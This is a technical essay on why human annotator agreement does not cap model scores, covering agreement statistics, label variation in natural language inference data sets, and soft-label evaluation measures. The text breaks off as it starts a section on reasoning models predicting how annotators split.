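Suppose two annotators check steps in worked solutions, and half of the steps are correct and half are faulty. Each annotator judges 80% of the steps correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64% of the steps (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). With only two labels, two wrong answers always match, so the annotators agree on 68% of the steps. Chance agreement is 50%, so κ is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. A model that never makes a mistake agrees with an annotator whenever that annotator is right, which is 80% of the time, so its κ with each annotator is 0.60.

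The annotators agree with each other less often than the perfect model agrees with either of them, because a mistake by either annotator can cause a disagreement between the two. An imperfect model can also score above human agreement. If it is right on a share a of the steps, and its mistakes are also independent, it matches each annotator on 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) of the steps. This exceeds 68% whenever a is above 0.8, so in this example the model scores above human agreement exactly when it is more accurate than the annotators.

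Mistakes in the answer key still limit the model's score. A perfect model scores 80% against one annotator's labels. A majority vote of three such annotators is right on 89.6% of the steps, so a perfect model scores 89.6% against that key, and 94.2% against a majority vote of five. A model that reliably scored 95% against the three-person key would be reproducing some of the key's mistakes, so those mistakes could not have been as random as the example assumes.

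Deleting the disputed items does not remove this limit. In the coin-flip model of Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, if two annotators agreed on 900 of 1,000 items, those 900 probably include about 100 hard ones on which both guessed and happened to match, because two coin flips match as often as they differ. A model that got every easy item right and guessed the rest would match about 850 of the 900 labels, or 94%, although the annotators agreed on only 90% of the original items.

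A third annotator helps, since three annotators who guess at random between two labels all agree only a quarter of the time, while two agree half the time. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that two annotators could disagree on no more than 33 of 1,000 items, a κ of 0.93, for the items they agree on to be at least 95% free of noise (at 95% confidence). None of the projects that labelled argument schemes came near that level of agreement.

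### If people divide over an item

The perfect model in these examples is possible only if there is a right answer. Suppose instead that 60% of careful readers call the bridge argument "convergent" and 40% call it "linked", and that neither group is mistaken. Two readers picked at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that answers "convergent" will match a random reader 60% of the time.

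The same thing happens with any number of labels and any split. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₖ be the shares of readers who choose each label, and let M be the largest share. Two random readers agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ². No share is larger than M, and the shares add up to 1, so

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ² ≤ Mp₁ + Mp₂ + … + Mpₖ = M

On any item, the most popular label agrees with readers more often than they agree with each other, unless readers are unanimous or divide evenly among the labels they use, in which case the two rates are equal. Averaged over a whole test, the most popular labels therefore agree with readers at least as often as readers agree with each other.

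M is also the highest average score any model can get when its answer is compared with a random reader's, because any answer other than the most common one matches fewer people. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) therefore defines the lowest possible error on an item as 1 − M, and averages this over the test to get the real ceiling. For the bridge argument, the lowest possible error is 40%.

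This makes a score above human agreement less impressive than it sounds. A model can beat the readers on the bridge argument by always giving the more popular answer, whether or not it can explain why readers prefer it. A model that always answered "linked" would match 40% of readers and fall below human agreement, even though that reading is as defensible as the other. A model that imitated readers perfectly, giving "convergent" 60% of the time and "linked" the other 40%, would only tie with them at 52%, so a model that scores above human agreement does so partly by giving the same answer every time.

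### Real systems and simulated annotators

Boguslav and Cohen looked for evidence that human agreement limits model scores, as did a professional literature search service they used, but neither found any. Richie and colleagues recount that Boguslav and Cohen instead found 20 systems in six papers that had outperformed human agreement, on tasks ranging from finding medical terms in clinical notes to detecting deception.

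Papers often compare a model's F1 score with the annotators' κ, although the two are different measures. Boguslav and Cohen argue that they are effectively equivalent when annotators pick phrases out of a text, because nearly every possible phrase goes unmarked. That argument would not hold for a task like labelling arguments as "linked" or "convergent".

Richie and colleagues avoided the problem by using the same measure for people and model, and by simulating both. Each simulated annotator saw a number, x, for each item and labeled the item positive with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Items with a high x nearly always got a positive label, items with a low x rarely did, and items with an x near zero did about half the time. Both annotators labeled the same 100 test items, and each labeled half of 1,000 training items. A simple statistical model learned the task from the training labels. Over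 100 repetitions, the model's κ with the annotators averaged about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the annotators.

The two simulated annotators follow the same rule, so they could equally be one person labelling the test twice. A model can therefore also score above a person's agreement with their own earlier labels.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied four things:

- how far apart the two annotators' thresholds for a positive label were
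- how consistently each annotator applied their own threshold
- how much the annotators relied on a second piece of information that the model never saw
- whether the model always gave its most probable answer or sometimes gave the other one

This produced 54 combinations, each run 400 times. The model's average score was above human agreement in 46 of them. In the other eight, the model lacked the second piece of information, and in seven of those its answers were also noisy. In at least one of the 46, the model's lead is due to chance. The annotators in that combination share a threshold and are at their least consistent, and the model is noisy and sees everything they see, so it is in effect a third annotator.

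The model's lead over human agreement was larger when the two annotators it learned from had thresholds further apart. If one annotator is strict and the other lenient, the model learns a threshold in between, so it is closer to each of them than they are to each other. As with the bridge argument, this does not make the model's threshold a better standard than either annotator's.

Richie and colleagues also simulated a combination they consider realistic, in which the annotators reach a κ of 0.61, their thresholds differ slightly, and the model lacks a little of their information. The model still scored above human agreement. They suspect that the ceiling looked plausible for so long because older models lacked much of the information that people used. Across the first set of simulations, agreement and model scores correlated at 0.48, so a low-agreement test does tend to produce low scores,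 and it would be easy to mistake that tendency for a limit.

### What agreement says about the annotators' accuracy

The simulations and the 80% example use annotators whose behavior is specified in advance, but in practice nobody knows how often annotators are right. For tasks where each item has one true label, *Humanly certifying superhuman classifiers* derives a limit on annotators' accuracy from their agreement alone.

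When two annotators are both right about an item, they agree on it, so their agreement rate is at least the share of items that both get right. If one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, that share is at least the product of their accuracies. For two equally accurate annotators, accuracy squared therefore cannot exceed the agreement rate. If they agree on 68% of items, each can be right on at most √0.68, or 82.5%, of all items, only slightly more than the 80% in the example.

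For K annotators who may differ in accuracy, the general bound is

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all K² pairs)

The K² pairs include each annotator paired with themselves, which counts as full agreement and loosens the bound. For the two annotators in the example, the bound is √((1 + 0.68) / 2), or 91.7%. Leaving out the self-pairs gives a tighter 82.5%, but the theorem does not strictly guarantee that figure. The two versions converge as annotators are added.

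When some items are harder than others, annotators tend to get the same ones right, so the assumption that their correctness is positively correlated is reasonable. In the paper's test of this, ten annotators named the most common shape in each of 100 pictures. An annotator was right 54.2% of the time overall and 58.6% of the time when another annotator was right.

The assumption can fail when annotators err in opposite directions. Suppose half the steps in a set of solutions are sound and half are faulty. A strict checker flags 40% of the sound steps, and a lenient one passes 40% of the faulty steps. If they make no other mistakes, each is right on 80% of the steps, but they agree on only 60% because they never err on the same step. The tighter bound would put their accuracy at no more than 77.5%, below the actual 80%.

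The paper uses the bound to test whether models are more accurate than people. One test case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With five annotators per item, the average annotator's accuracy is at most 90.4% under the strict bound and at most 87.9% under the tighter version. SemBERT, a model from 2020, matched the gold labels on 91.9% of items. The tighter figure implies that pairs of annotators agreed on about 77% of items (0.879²), so SemBERT's score was about 15 points above human agreement. The paper concludes that SemBERT was almost certainly more accurate than the average annotator.

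This conclusion is less secure than the bound on the annotators' accuracy, because mistakes that people share affect the two halves of the comparison differently. On the human side, shared mistakes make the bound useless but leave it valid. If two annotators make identical mistakes on 40% of items and get the rest right, they agree on everything, so the bound is 100% even though their accuracy is 60%.

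The paper treats the model's score against gold labels as a minimum for its real accuracy. That holds only if the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one when the gold label is wrong. A model trained on the same people's labels may well have learned their mistakes. Say the gold label is wrong on 10 of 100 items, and a model repeats all ten mistakes while getting 82 of the other 90 items right. It scores 92%, but its real accuracy is 82%. The paper recommends collecting a small set of trusted answers to check for this. It could do so for the shapes and for a similar task with colours, but the inference corpus had no such set, and it is doubtful that every item in that corpus has one true label.

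### Ratings on a scale

Many judgments about reasoning are ratings, such as a score from 0 to 10 for the strength of an argument. Psychologists worked out the corresponding limits for ratings more than a century ago, and Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, applies them to scores of spoken English. About 80 trained raters scored the same 140 recordings of people, nearly all of them learners, speaking English in role-played conversations. Few if any data sets on reasoning have 80 ratings per item, and the formulas are the same for reasoning as for fluency.

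On fluency, the rankings that two raters gave the recordings had an average correlation of only 0.39. Yet the average of all 80 ratings is very dependable. The Spearman–Brown formula shows why. If one rater's scores have reliability r, which is roughly the correlation between two raters, the average of k raters has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Uehara puts r at 0.371. For 80 raters, R is 29.68 / 30.31, or 0.979. Averaging nearly cancels out each rater's quirks but keeps whatever the raters have in common.

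The attenuation formula then gives the effect of unreliable scores on a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. A perfect automatic scorer has a reliability of 1 and a true correlation of 1, so its correlation with the 80-rater average could reach √0.979, or 0.99. One more rater who judges the same quality as the others, but with a reliability of 0.371, should reach a correlation of √(0.371 × 0.979), or about 0.60, and Uehara measured 0.62.

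The same formulas give the limits for smaller panels:

| Raters in the average | Reliability of the average | Highest correlation for a perfect scorer | Expected correlation for one further rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Even against a single rater, a perfect scorer would reach 0.61, well above the 0.39 at which raters correlate with each other. (The formulas are for ordinary correlations and Uehara's are mostly rank correlations, so they are approximate here.)

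Uehara's scorer combines measurements of pauses and speed with a language model's rating of the transcript. On the 130 learner recordings with usable audio, its scores correlated at 0.818 with the average of 80 raters, or about 0.83 after correcting for the small amount of noise in that average. By the same arithmetic, the scorer would correlate at about 0.66 with the average of three raters and at 0.50 with a single rater. A researcher with only three raters might therefore report a mediocre result for the same system.

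The "single-human ceiling" in Uehara's title is the 0.62 that an average rater achieves, and "baseline" would be a better name for it. It is a rather low baseline, since the median rater reached 0.73 and the best reached 0.88. The gap between the average and the median suggests that some very poor raters pulled the average down. The scorer did better than 81% of the raters but was still well short of 0.99.

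Shared mistakes are a problem for these formulas too, because the formulas treat only differences between raters as error. If all 80 raters marked down a particular accent, their average would be just as reliable, and a scorer could approach 0.99 only by marking down that accent too.

### Ceilings drawn from too few people

Most tests have about three annotators per item, and with so few, the ceiling depends heavily on whether a rater's own scores are included in the average they are compared with. The rater who should correlate at 0.60 with everyone else's average should correlate at only about 0.45 with the average of the other two in a panel of three such raters. If the average includes the rater's own scores, the expected correlation rises to 0.76, because the rater is partly agreeing with themselves. A model has no such advantage, so comparing it with the 0.76 would be unfair. A fair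 test leaves one rater out and compares both that rater and the model with the remaining raters. The same precaution applies when models act as judges.

Labels have a similar problem. Suppose the bridge argument divides readers 60/40, and a team collects three labels. All three will match 28% of the time, and otherwise the vote will be two to one. The majority label's average share is therefore 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × ⅔, or 76%. A team that takes this as the ceiling will set it 16 points too high, and a model that always gives the best possible answer will seem to have plenty of room for improvement. The majority of the three labels would match a fourth reader only 53% of the time.

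Inoshita deals with this by dividing each item's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the models. If the same labels were used for both, chance variation in those labels would affect both the ceiling and the score, so the two would not be independent. But GoEmotions, the paper's main data set, has an average of 3.4 annotators per text, so one group often contains two people and the other contains one. Two labels give very little evidence of how a whole population would divide.

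Inoshita shows that different statistical corrections for small samples give very different estimates of how many of a classifier's errors were unavoidable. For one emotion classifier, the estimates ranged from 38% to 103%, so the same labels could be used to argue that it had much room to improve or none. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had done better than the best possible model, and Inoshita takes it as a sign that something is wrong with the estimate or the data. Inoshita claims only that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

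### Re-reading the disputed labels

Another way to compare a model with its answer key is to look at the items on which they differ. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) did this with sentences from the UKP corpus, which crowd workers had labelled as arguments for a position, arguments against it, or no argument. Of 200 sentences about the minimum wage, OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from the key on 31, its o3-mini on 35, and at least one of the two models on 46.

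After re-reading the 46 cases, the researchers decided that the annotators had been wrong in 13 of GPT-4o's 31 and 10 of o3-mini's 35. In a few more, they judged both the model and the annotators wrong. Many of the sentences that GPT-4o had labeled "no argument" did sound argumentative, but it was unclear which side they supported without the surrounding discussion.

Crediting the models with these cases raises GPT-4o from 84.5% to 91% and o3-mini from 82.5% to 87.5%. Pietroń and colleagues rightly call these higher figures premature. Reviewing only the disagreements can raise a model's score but never lower it. If a model and the annotators made the same mistake, the item counts as correct and nobody reviews it.

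GPT-4o agreed with the key on 169 of the 200 sentences, and the review added 13, for a total of 182. If 5 of the 169 agreed labels were also wrong, the total would fall to 177, or 88.5%. If 13 of them (7.7%) were wrong, the total would return to 169, erasing the improvement. For o3-mini, 10 errors among the 165 agreed labels would erase it.

Pietroń and colleagues guess that such mistakes are rare, since the sentences on which people and models agree are probably easier. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the study, reports a larger check that offers some support for this. GPT-5.2 differed from the key on 442 of 2,000 sampled sentences about abortion, and one annotator relabelled all 442. The annotator sided with the model on 87, or 20%, and judged the other 355 to be real mistakes by the model. In the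 GPT-4o check, the annotators had been at fault in a larger share of the cases, 42%.

Nearly all the reversals were on the 205 sentences that the annotator considered borderline, which may have no single right answer. On the other 237, the annotator overturned only 6 of the original labels, or 2.5%. If the sentences where GPT-5.2 matched the original label are mostly clear ones with a similar error rate, about 39 of its 1,558 "correct" answers were wrong. Counting both these errors and the 87 reversals would raise its accuracy from 77.9% to 80.3%. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss these errors and put its accuracy at 82.3%, almost doubling the apparent gain.

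That estimate depends on one annotator's opinion of sentences that were all in dispute, and the researchers could have replaced it with a measurement without much more work. In the minimum-wage test, if they had also re-read a random 40 of GPT-4o's 169 agreed sentences and found no mistakes, they could have been 95% confident that the model's accuracy was higher than 84.5%.

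## Natural language inference: disagreement that more labels do not remove

If annotators disagree only because each of them sometimes makes mistakes, a large enough panel will settle almost every item, but if they read the items differently, a larger panel will just measure the split more precisely. Natural language inference is a good task for testing which is happening, because the items are short and a crowd worker can label one in ten to fifteen seconds.

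Each item is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The annotator assumes the premise is true and labels the hypothesis as true ("entailment"), false ("contradiction") or possibly either ("neutral"). In one item from the Stanford corpus, the premise describes a person at sunrise who "is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them", and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Three of the first five annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the gold label is entailment. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for this item and got 50 of each. Parachutes normally bring people down safely, but gliding is not quite falling, and a safe landing doesn't necessarily follow from the premise.

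A logician would choose neutral, because in formal semantics a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is. Language technology researchers have used a looser definition since 2006, based on what a typical reader would infer. Some linguists wanted stricter rules about how much background knowledge to allow. Christopher Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators, and the creators of most later data sets followed that advice. The 50 entailment labels would be errors under strict rules, but the looser definition gives no right answer for the parachute example because readers have no typical inference about it.

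### Fifty raters, then a hundred

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 pairs from each of five data sets and had 50 people rate each pair. Raters moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

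They reasoned that if a pair has one true answer and raters miss it by random amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve. They set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted the rest in two ways, with one curve and with a mixture of as many curves as the data supported. Then they checked which fit predicted the ten ratings better. Most pairs had a single curve, but for 20% of them the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two fits differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better. In one of the divided pairs, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

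The 20% figure may be a little high because ratings near the end of a slider pile up on one side and trail off on the other, and two curves can fit that shape better than one even when all raters agree. A recurring second cluster also shows only that some raters reliably answer differently, which would happen if a fifth of them had misread the instructions in the same way.

Adding context did not reduce disagreement in an experiment that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call exploratory. They tested whether raters disagree because a lone sentence leaves them to imagine different situations. People rated the same inferences as bare words, then in sentences, then with a whole paragraph of context, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain some of the increase. But fatigue should scatter the ratings rather than divide raters into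 camps, and the mixture's advantage over the single curve also roughly doubled between words and sentences. That advantage didn't change between sentences and paragraphs.

Nie and colleagues went back to the usual three labels. Their data set, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 3,113 items from the Stanford corpus and from MNLI, a similar collection based on fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. They chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed with the gold label. (ChaosNLI also covers 1,532 items from a related task, choosing the likelier explanation for a story's ending.)

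More labels did settle some of these disputes. In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original annotators voted three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new labels were neutral. The seven dissenting labels are about what ordinary mistakes would produce, since experienced workers got only about 92% of the hidden check questions right, and nearly everyone agrees on the answers to those. Overall, the new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the Stanford items and 32% of the MNLI items.

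Labeling mistakes can't explain the disagreement on the parachute item, and a new panel would probably split on it again. Nie and colleagues had 100 different people label a sample of 200 items from each set. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the average distance between the two panels' label distributions was below 0.07 for both inference sets. No model they tested got closer than 0.22 to the human distribution.

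Those models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are long out of date, but their errors show how disputed items affect a test. They matched the majority label about 90% of the time on the items with the most agreement and about 50% of the time on the items with the least. Nie and colleagues question whether comparing models on the disputed part of a benchmark is useful, since the majority label there is nearly arbitrary.

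The majority labels were less random than the disagreement suggests. The second panel picked the same majority label as the first on 94% of the sampled Stanford items and 86% of the MNLI ones, while the best model's accuracy was 79% and 64%, respectively. So the models sometimes failed to predict which reading most people prefer, but that may not be a failure to reason.

### Variation as information

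Drawing on findings like these, *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposes the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that two people cannot both be right. A single gold label makes sense for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird. Plank argues that when several answers are plausible, a single label causes problems at every stage. The data set no longer records that annotators gave different answers, the model learns to prefer one answer, and the test then marks the others wrong.

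Plank therefore asks teams to publish every annotator's labels and to score models against the whole label distribution as well as the top label. Many researchers who had proposed ways of learning from variation were still testing them against gold labels, which are poorly suited to showing whether a model has learned that people differ.

How far to follow this advice depends on how much of the variation is worth keeping. Plank treats errors separately and says that telling them apart from real variation is an open challenge. *VariErr NLI* (2024), which Plank co-wrote, puts more weight on errors and argues that they are often hidden among legitimate differences. A model trained on a distribution that includes careless labels would learn to be uncertain about answers that nobody doubts.

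### Asking annotators to explain themselves

For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI. Three were apparently students of computational linguistics and one was the paper's first author. They could give an item more than one label, but had to explain each in a sentence. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether every explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still approved of their own explanation.

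By this test, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, counting each distinct label once per item. Krippendorff's α rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the explanations that their own writers had not approved. The items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so errors were common but most of the variation remained.

In another test, the researchers kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, which raised α to 0.69. Some of that rise is automatic, since removing explanations that others reject is bound to increase agreement. Annotators' judgments of their own explanations can also conflict with their colleagues' judgments. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the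 text gives a price of 5 or 6 cents, then rejected this explanation on review, although two of the other three accepted it.

The annotator was right to withdraw it, because the highest price can't be inferred from the lowest. But a withdrawal isn't always proof of a mistake. Annotators saw everyone's explanations in the second round, and someone with an unusual but defensible reading may have given it up after seeing that the other three disagreed. Hiding the annotators' names makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

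Annotators' explanations are a better guide to which labels are mistakes than the number of people who chose each label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. The annotators who had given the other 65 stood by them. Ranking by the judgments of each annotator's three colleagues, who had read the explanations, found 47 errors in the top hundred. GPT-4, which also read the explanations, found 46.

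### Asking the same question twice

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, separate slips from opinions without asking for reasons. They want to know each person's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they could answer the same question many times with no memory of earlier answers. Let f be the chance that a single answer differs from the primary label. With two possible labels, a person's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip. If this happens at a rate r, then

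r = 2f(1 − f), so f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

One of their data sets consists of online comments that annotators marked as toxic or not. On comments where the annotators split about 60 to 40, people who saw a comment twice contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes f about 0.176.

The next step is to undo the slips. If a share s of people have "toxic" as their primary label, the observed share of toxic labels is s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f. Solving for s gives

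s = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

For a comment with six toxic labels out of ten, s = (0.6 − 0.176) / 0.648, or about 0.65, so slips had made opinion look more evenly divided than it was. The paper's worked example gives nearly the same proportions, with 54% toxic, 28% not toxic, and the remaining 18% set aside as non-primary labels. If the observed minority is smaller than f, the method removes it completely, much as a majority vote would. An even split stays even whatever f is, so no correction of this kind could produce a majority on the parachute item.

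With this correction, researchers can measure how well the best possible single answer would match people's judgments. A classifier that always gives the majority label gets a perfect score on an ordinary test. Against primary labels, its ROC AUC on the toxic comments fell from 1.0 to 0.73, where guessing gets 0.5. On a task that involves identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, its accuracy was still 99.7%. Gordon and colleagues did not test any inference data, so we can't assume that people label it as inconsistently as they label toxic comments.

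Repeating questions and asking for explanations catch different mistakes. An annotator who thinks "neutral" means "I'm not sure" will give the same wrong answer every time, so the deconvolution will count it as an opinion. Writing out a reason might expose the misunderstanding. Someone who finds two readings equally good could give both labels in VariErr, but the deconvolution would treat one of them as noise, a problem Gordon and colleagues acknowledge.

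In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) use one statistical model to separate different sources of error: item difficulty, an annotator's lasting habits, and temporary conditions such as tiredness. A fourth component, "relational alignment", extends the model to tasks where the true label may differ from person to person. The researchers found evidence of all four components in the VariErr labels.

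### The reasons behind the labels

People can also give the same answer for different reasons, as the annotators of the Swedish forum threads did. In one VariErr premise, an unnamed group made little effort to convert local people or expand its territory "despite the Jesuit presence in Asia". The hypothesis is that the Jesuits helped to convert local residents, which allowed them to expand. All four annotators labelled this a contradiction. In their explanations, three mentioned the lack of effort to convert people. The fourth mentioned only territory, and on review answered "I don't know" when judging whether that explanation made sense.

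In 2025, Hong and colleagues proposed LiTEx, a scheme that sorts explanations like these into eight categories, including logical conflict, factual knowledge and inferences about what a speaker means. They later applied it to the VariErr items. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used the results to examine a likely source of disagreement. Words such as "no", "every", "most" and "only" change which inferences a sentence allows. "No dogs bark" implies that no puppies bark, but "some dogs bark" doesn't imply that some puppies do. If only some annotators take this into account, annotators should disagree about hypotheses with such words.

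Choi measured disagreement on the 3,113 ChaosNLI inference items by entropy, which is 0 when everyone chooses the same label and is highest when the labels are equally common. Formal structure explained only 3% to 5% of the variation in entropy between items. Where the VariErr and LiTEx data overlapped, hypotheses with and without these words had about the same share of errors and mix of explanations.

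Among Choi's examples, the item closest to a three-way tie has none of the words in question. Its premise is that tourist information offices "can be very helpful", and its hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful. Annotators gave 25 entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction labels, probably because some readers take "can be" as a hint that many offices aren't. Training in logic would do little to resolve such disagreements. However, Choi's sample contains only items that people had already disputed, and the program that tagged the sentences used simple rules, so formal structure might matter more in inference data as a whole.

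### Building and using soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer. If nᵢ of N annotators choose label i, its share is pᵢ = nᵢ / N, so the shares for the tourist office example are 0.25, 0.49 and 0.26. A team can first remove labels that annotators withdrew, as in VariErr, or use deconvolution to correct for slips.

Models usually learn to classify by minimising cross-entropy. If the model gives label i a probability of qᵢ, the cross-entropy is

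CE(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

With a gold label, one share is 1 and the others are 0, so the cross-entropy reduces to −log q, where q is the model's probability for the gold label. This loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training makes the model more certain even on items that people disagree about. With a soft label, the cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. Each training step changes the model's internal score for a label in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ, the human share minus the model's probability. If the share is 0.3 and the probability is 0.2, the score rises, and the changes shrink to zero as the two values converge. The average loss is the same as when training on every annotator's label as a separate example.

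In 2022 Plank found this kind of training more promising for images than for language, though there was little evidence. Language researchers more often kept the gold label as the main target and added the human distribution as a second one.

Cross-entropy can also serve as a score, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend it. Its lowest possible value is the entropy of the human shares, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, so even a perfect match doesn't score zero unless everyone agrees. Subtracting H(p) removes this floor and gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

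KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q) / 2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

It is the same in both directions and never infinite. Nie and colleagues report its square root, which they call a distance, so figures labelled "JSD" in different papers may not be comparable. Total variation distance is simpler, half the sum of the absolute differences:

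TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose 60% of people label an item entailment, 30% neutral and 10% contradiction. Models A and B both choose entailment, but B is much more confident. The last column is for a system that gives every label the same probability.

| | Model A | Model B | Equal guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.33 each |
| Matches the gold label | Yes | Yes | No preference |
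| Cross-entropy with the gold label | 0.36 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| Cross-entropy with the human shares (minimum 0.90) | 0.93 | 1.85 | 1.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.007 | 0.130 | 0.053 |
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

(All logarithms are natural, and lower is better in every row of scores.)

A and B have the same accuracy, and B scores much better on cross-entropy with the gold label. A scores better on every measure that uses the human shares. Total variation is the easiest of these to interpret because it is the share of people who would have to change their answers to match the model's distribution, which is 10% for A and 38% for B. Cross-entropy with the human shares penalizes B most heavily because B gave only a 1% probability to a label that 30% of people chose. That label accounts for 1.38 of B's 1.85.

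The equal guess also beats B on every score that uses the human shares, although it doesn't identify the most popular answer. On ChaosNLI's MNLI items, equal guessing also came closer to the human distribution than any model did, by both of the measures that Nie and colleagues used. DistilBERT had the best Kullback–Leibler divergence of the models but the lowest accuracy. A good distribution score may only mean that a model spreads its probability widely, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy. More recent models that reason at length before answering have a related weakness. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the written reasoning determines the top answer but has little influence on how the rest of the probability is distributed.

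The right score also depends on what the model is for. A website has to remove a comment or leave it up, and Gordon and colleagues point out that a model could predict the split perfectly and still make decisions that many users reject. On the item in the table, A and B would both answer "entailment", and 40% of people would disagree with that answer. A's better distribution is useful only if a later step uses it, for example by sending disputed items to a person.

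### How far to trust a soft label

The test items in the Stanford corpus and MNLI have five labels each, too few to estimate a distribution. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five annotators picks the rarest label. The shares from five annotators will differ from the true ones by an average total variation distance of 0.23, so even a model that knew the true shares exactly would seem to be that far off. With 100 annotators, the average error falls to about 0.05. Model A's real distance of 0.10 would be detectable with 100 annotators but not with five.

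Even a large panel represents only the people in it. ChaosNLI's annotators were crowd workers who had passed a test that about 40% of applicants for the inference items failed. The researchers later blocked another 14% for poor answers. The remaining workers saw the "correct" label whenever they got a check question wrong, which may have led them towards a common standard. Linguists, lawyers or schoolchildren might well split differently on the parachute example, and none of these distributions would be the true one for readers in general.

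A model can also match the human shares without having good reasons for any of the answers. It might have learned from similar sentences that "can be" tends to produce a split, without being able to explain why someone would read the phrase either way. The human shares probably also include some mistakes, which a perfect match would reproduce.

### Fewer items with more answers

Collecting 100 labels per item is expensive, so a team with a fixed budget usually has to label fewer items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used simulations to find out when so many labels are worth collecting. They based the simulated ratings on real data sets, including ratings of how toxic or offensive online posts are. They compared an ideal model, which drew its answers from the same distribution as the people, with a slightly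 distorted copy, and measured how reliably a significance test detected that the ideal model was better.

When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting more ratings on fewer items often made the comparison more reproducible, up to about 100 ratings per item. For example, 2,500 ratings would cover 25 items with 100 ratings each instead of 500 items with five each. When the score was the average gap between the model's mean rating and the human mean, a significant result required at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items.

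The best split between items and ratings per item depends on the score. If a test only counts how many items each model wins, extra ratings on an item seldom change the winner, so it is better to buy more items. Extra ratings help more when the score uses the size of the gap between models, because any noise in an item's average affects the result. Soft-label scores also depend on the size of the gap, so they probably behave the same way, although Homan and colleagues simulated numerical ratings and not the three inference labels. They also assumed that the items are a fair sample of the task, but a set of 25 inference items could easily contain nothing like the parachute example.

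## Reasoning models asked to predict how people will split

Some researchers have asked language models to predict how people's labels would split, instead of paying for 100 labels per item. For the parachute item, a good prediction would be half entailment and half neutral. A team could use a model that did this reliably to find which answers in its key are contested. Models that reason at length before answering seem well suited to this because they can consider several readings, although much of their training is on mathematics and code, where problems have one right answer.

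### Sixty ways of asking

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, used three tasks: detecting hate speech, classifying emotions in Reddit comments, and judging which chatbot replies are more helpful. They split the emotion task into three yes-or-no questions, giving five data sets in total. For each item, a model had to estimate the share of annotators who would say yes.

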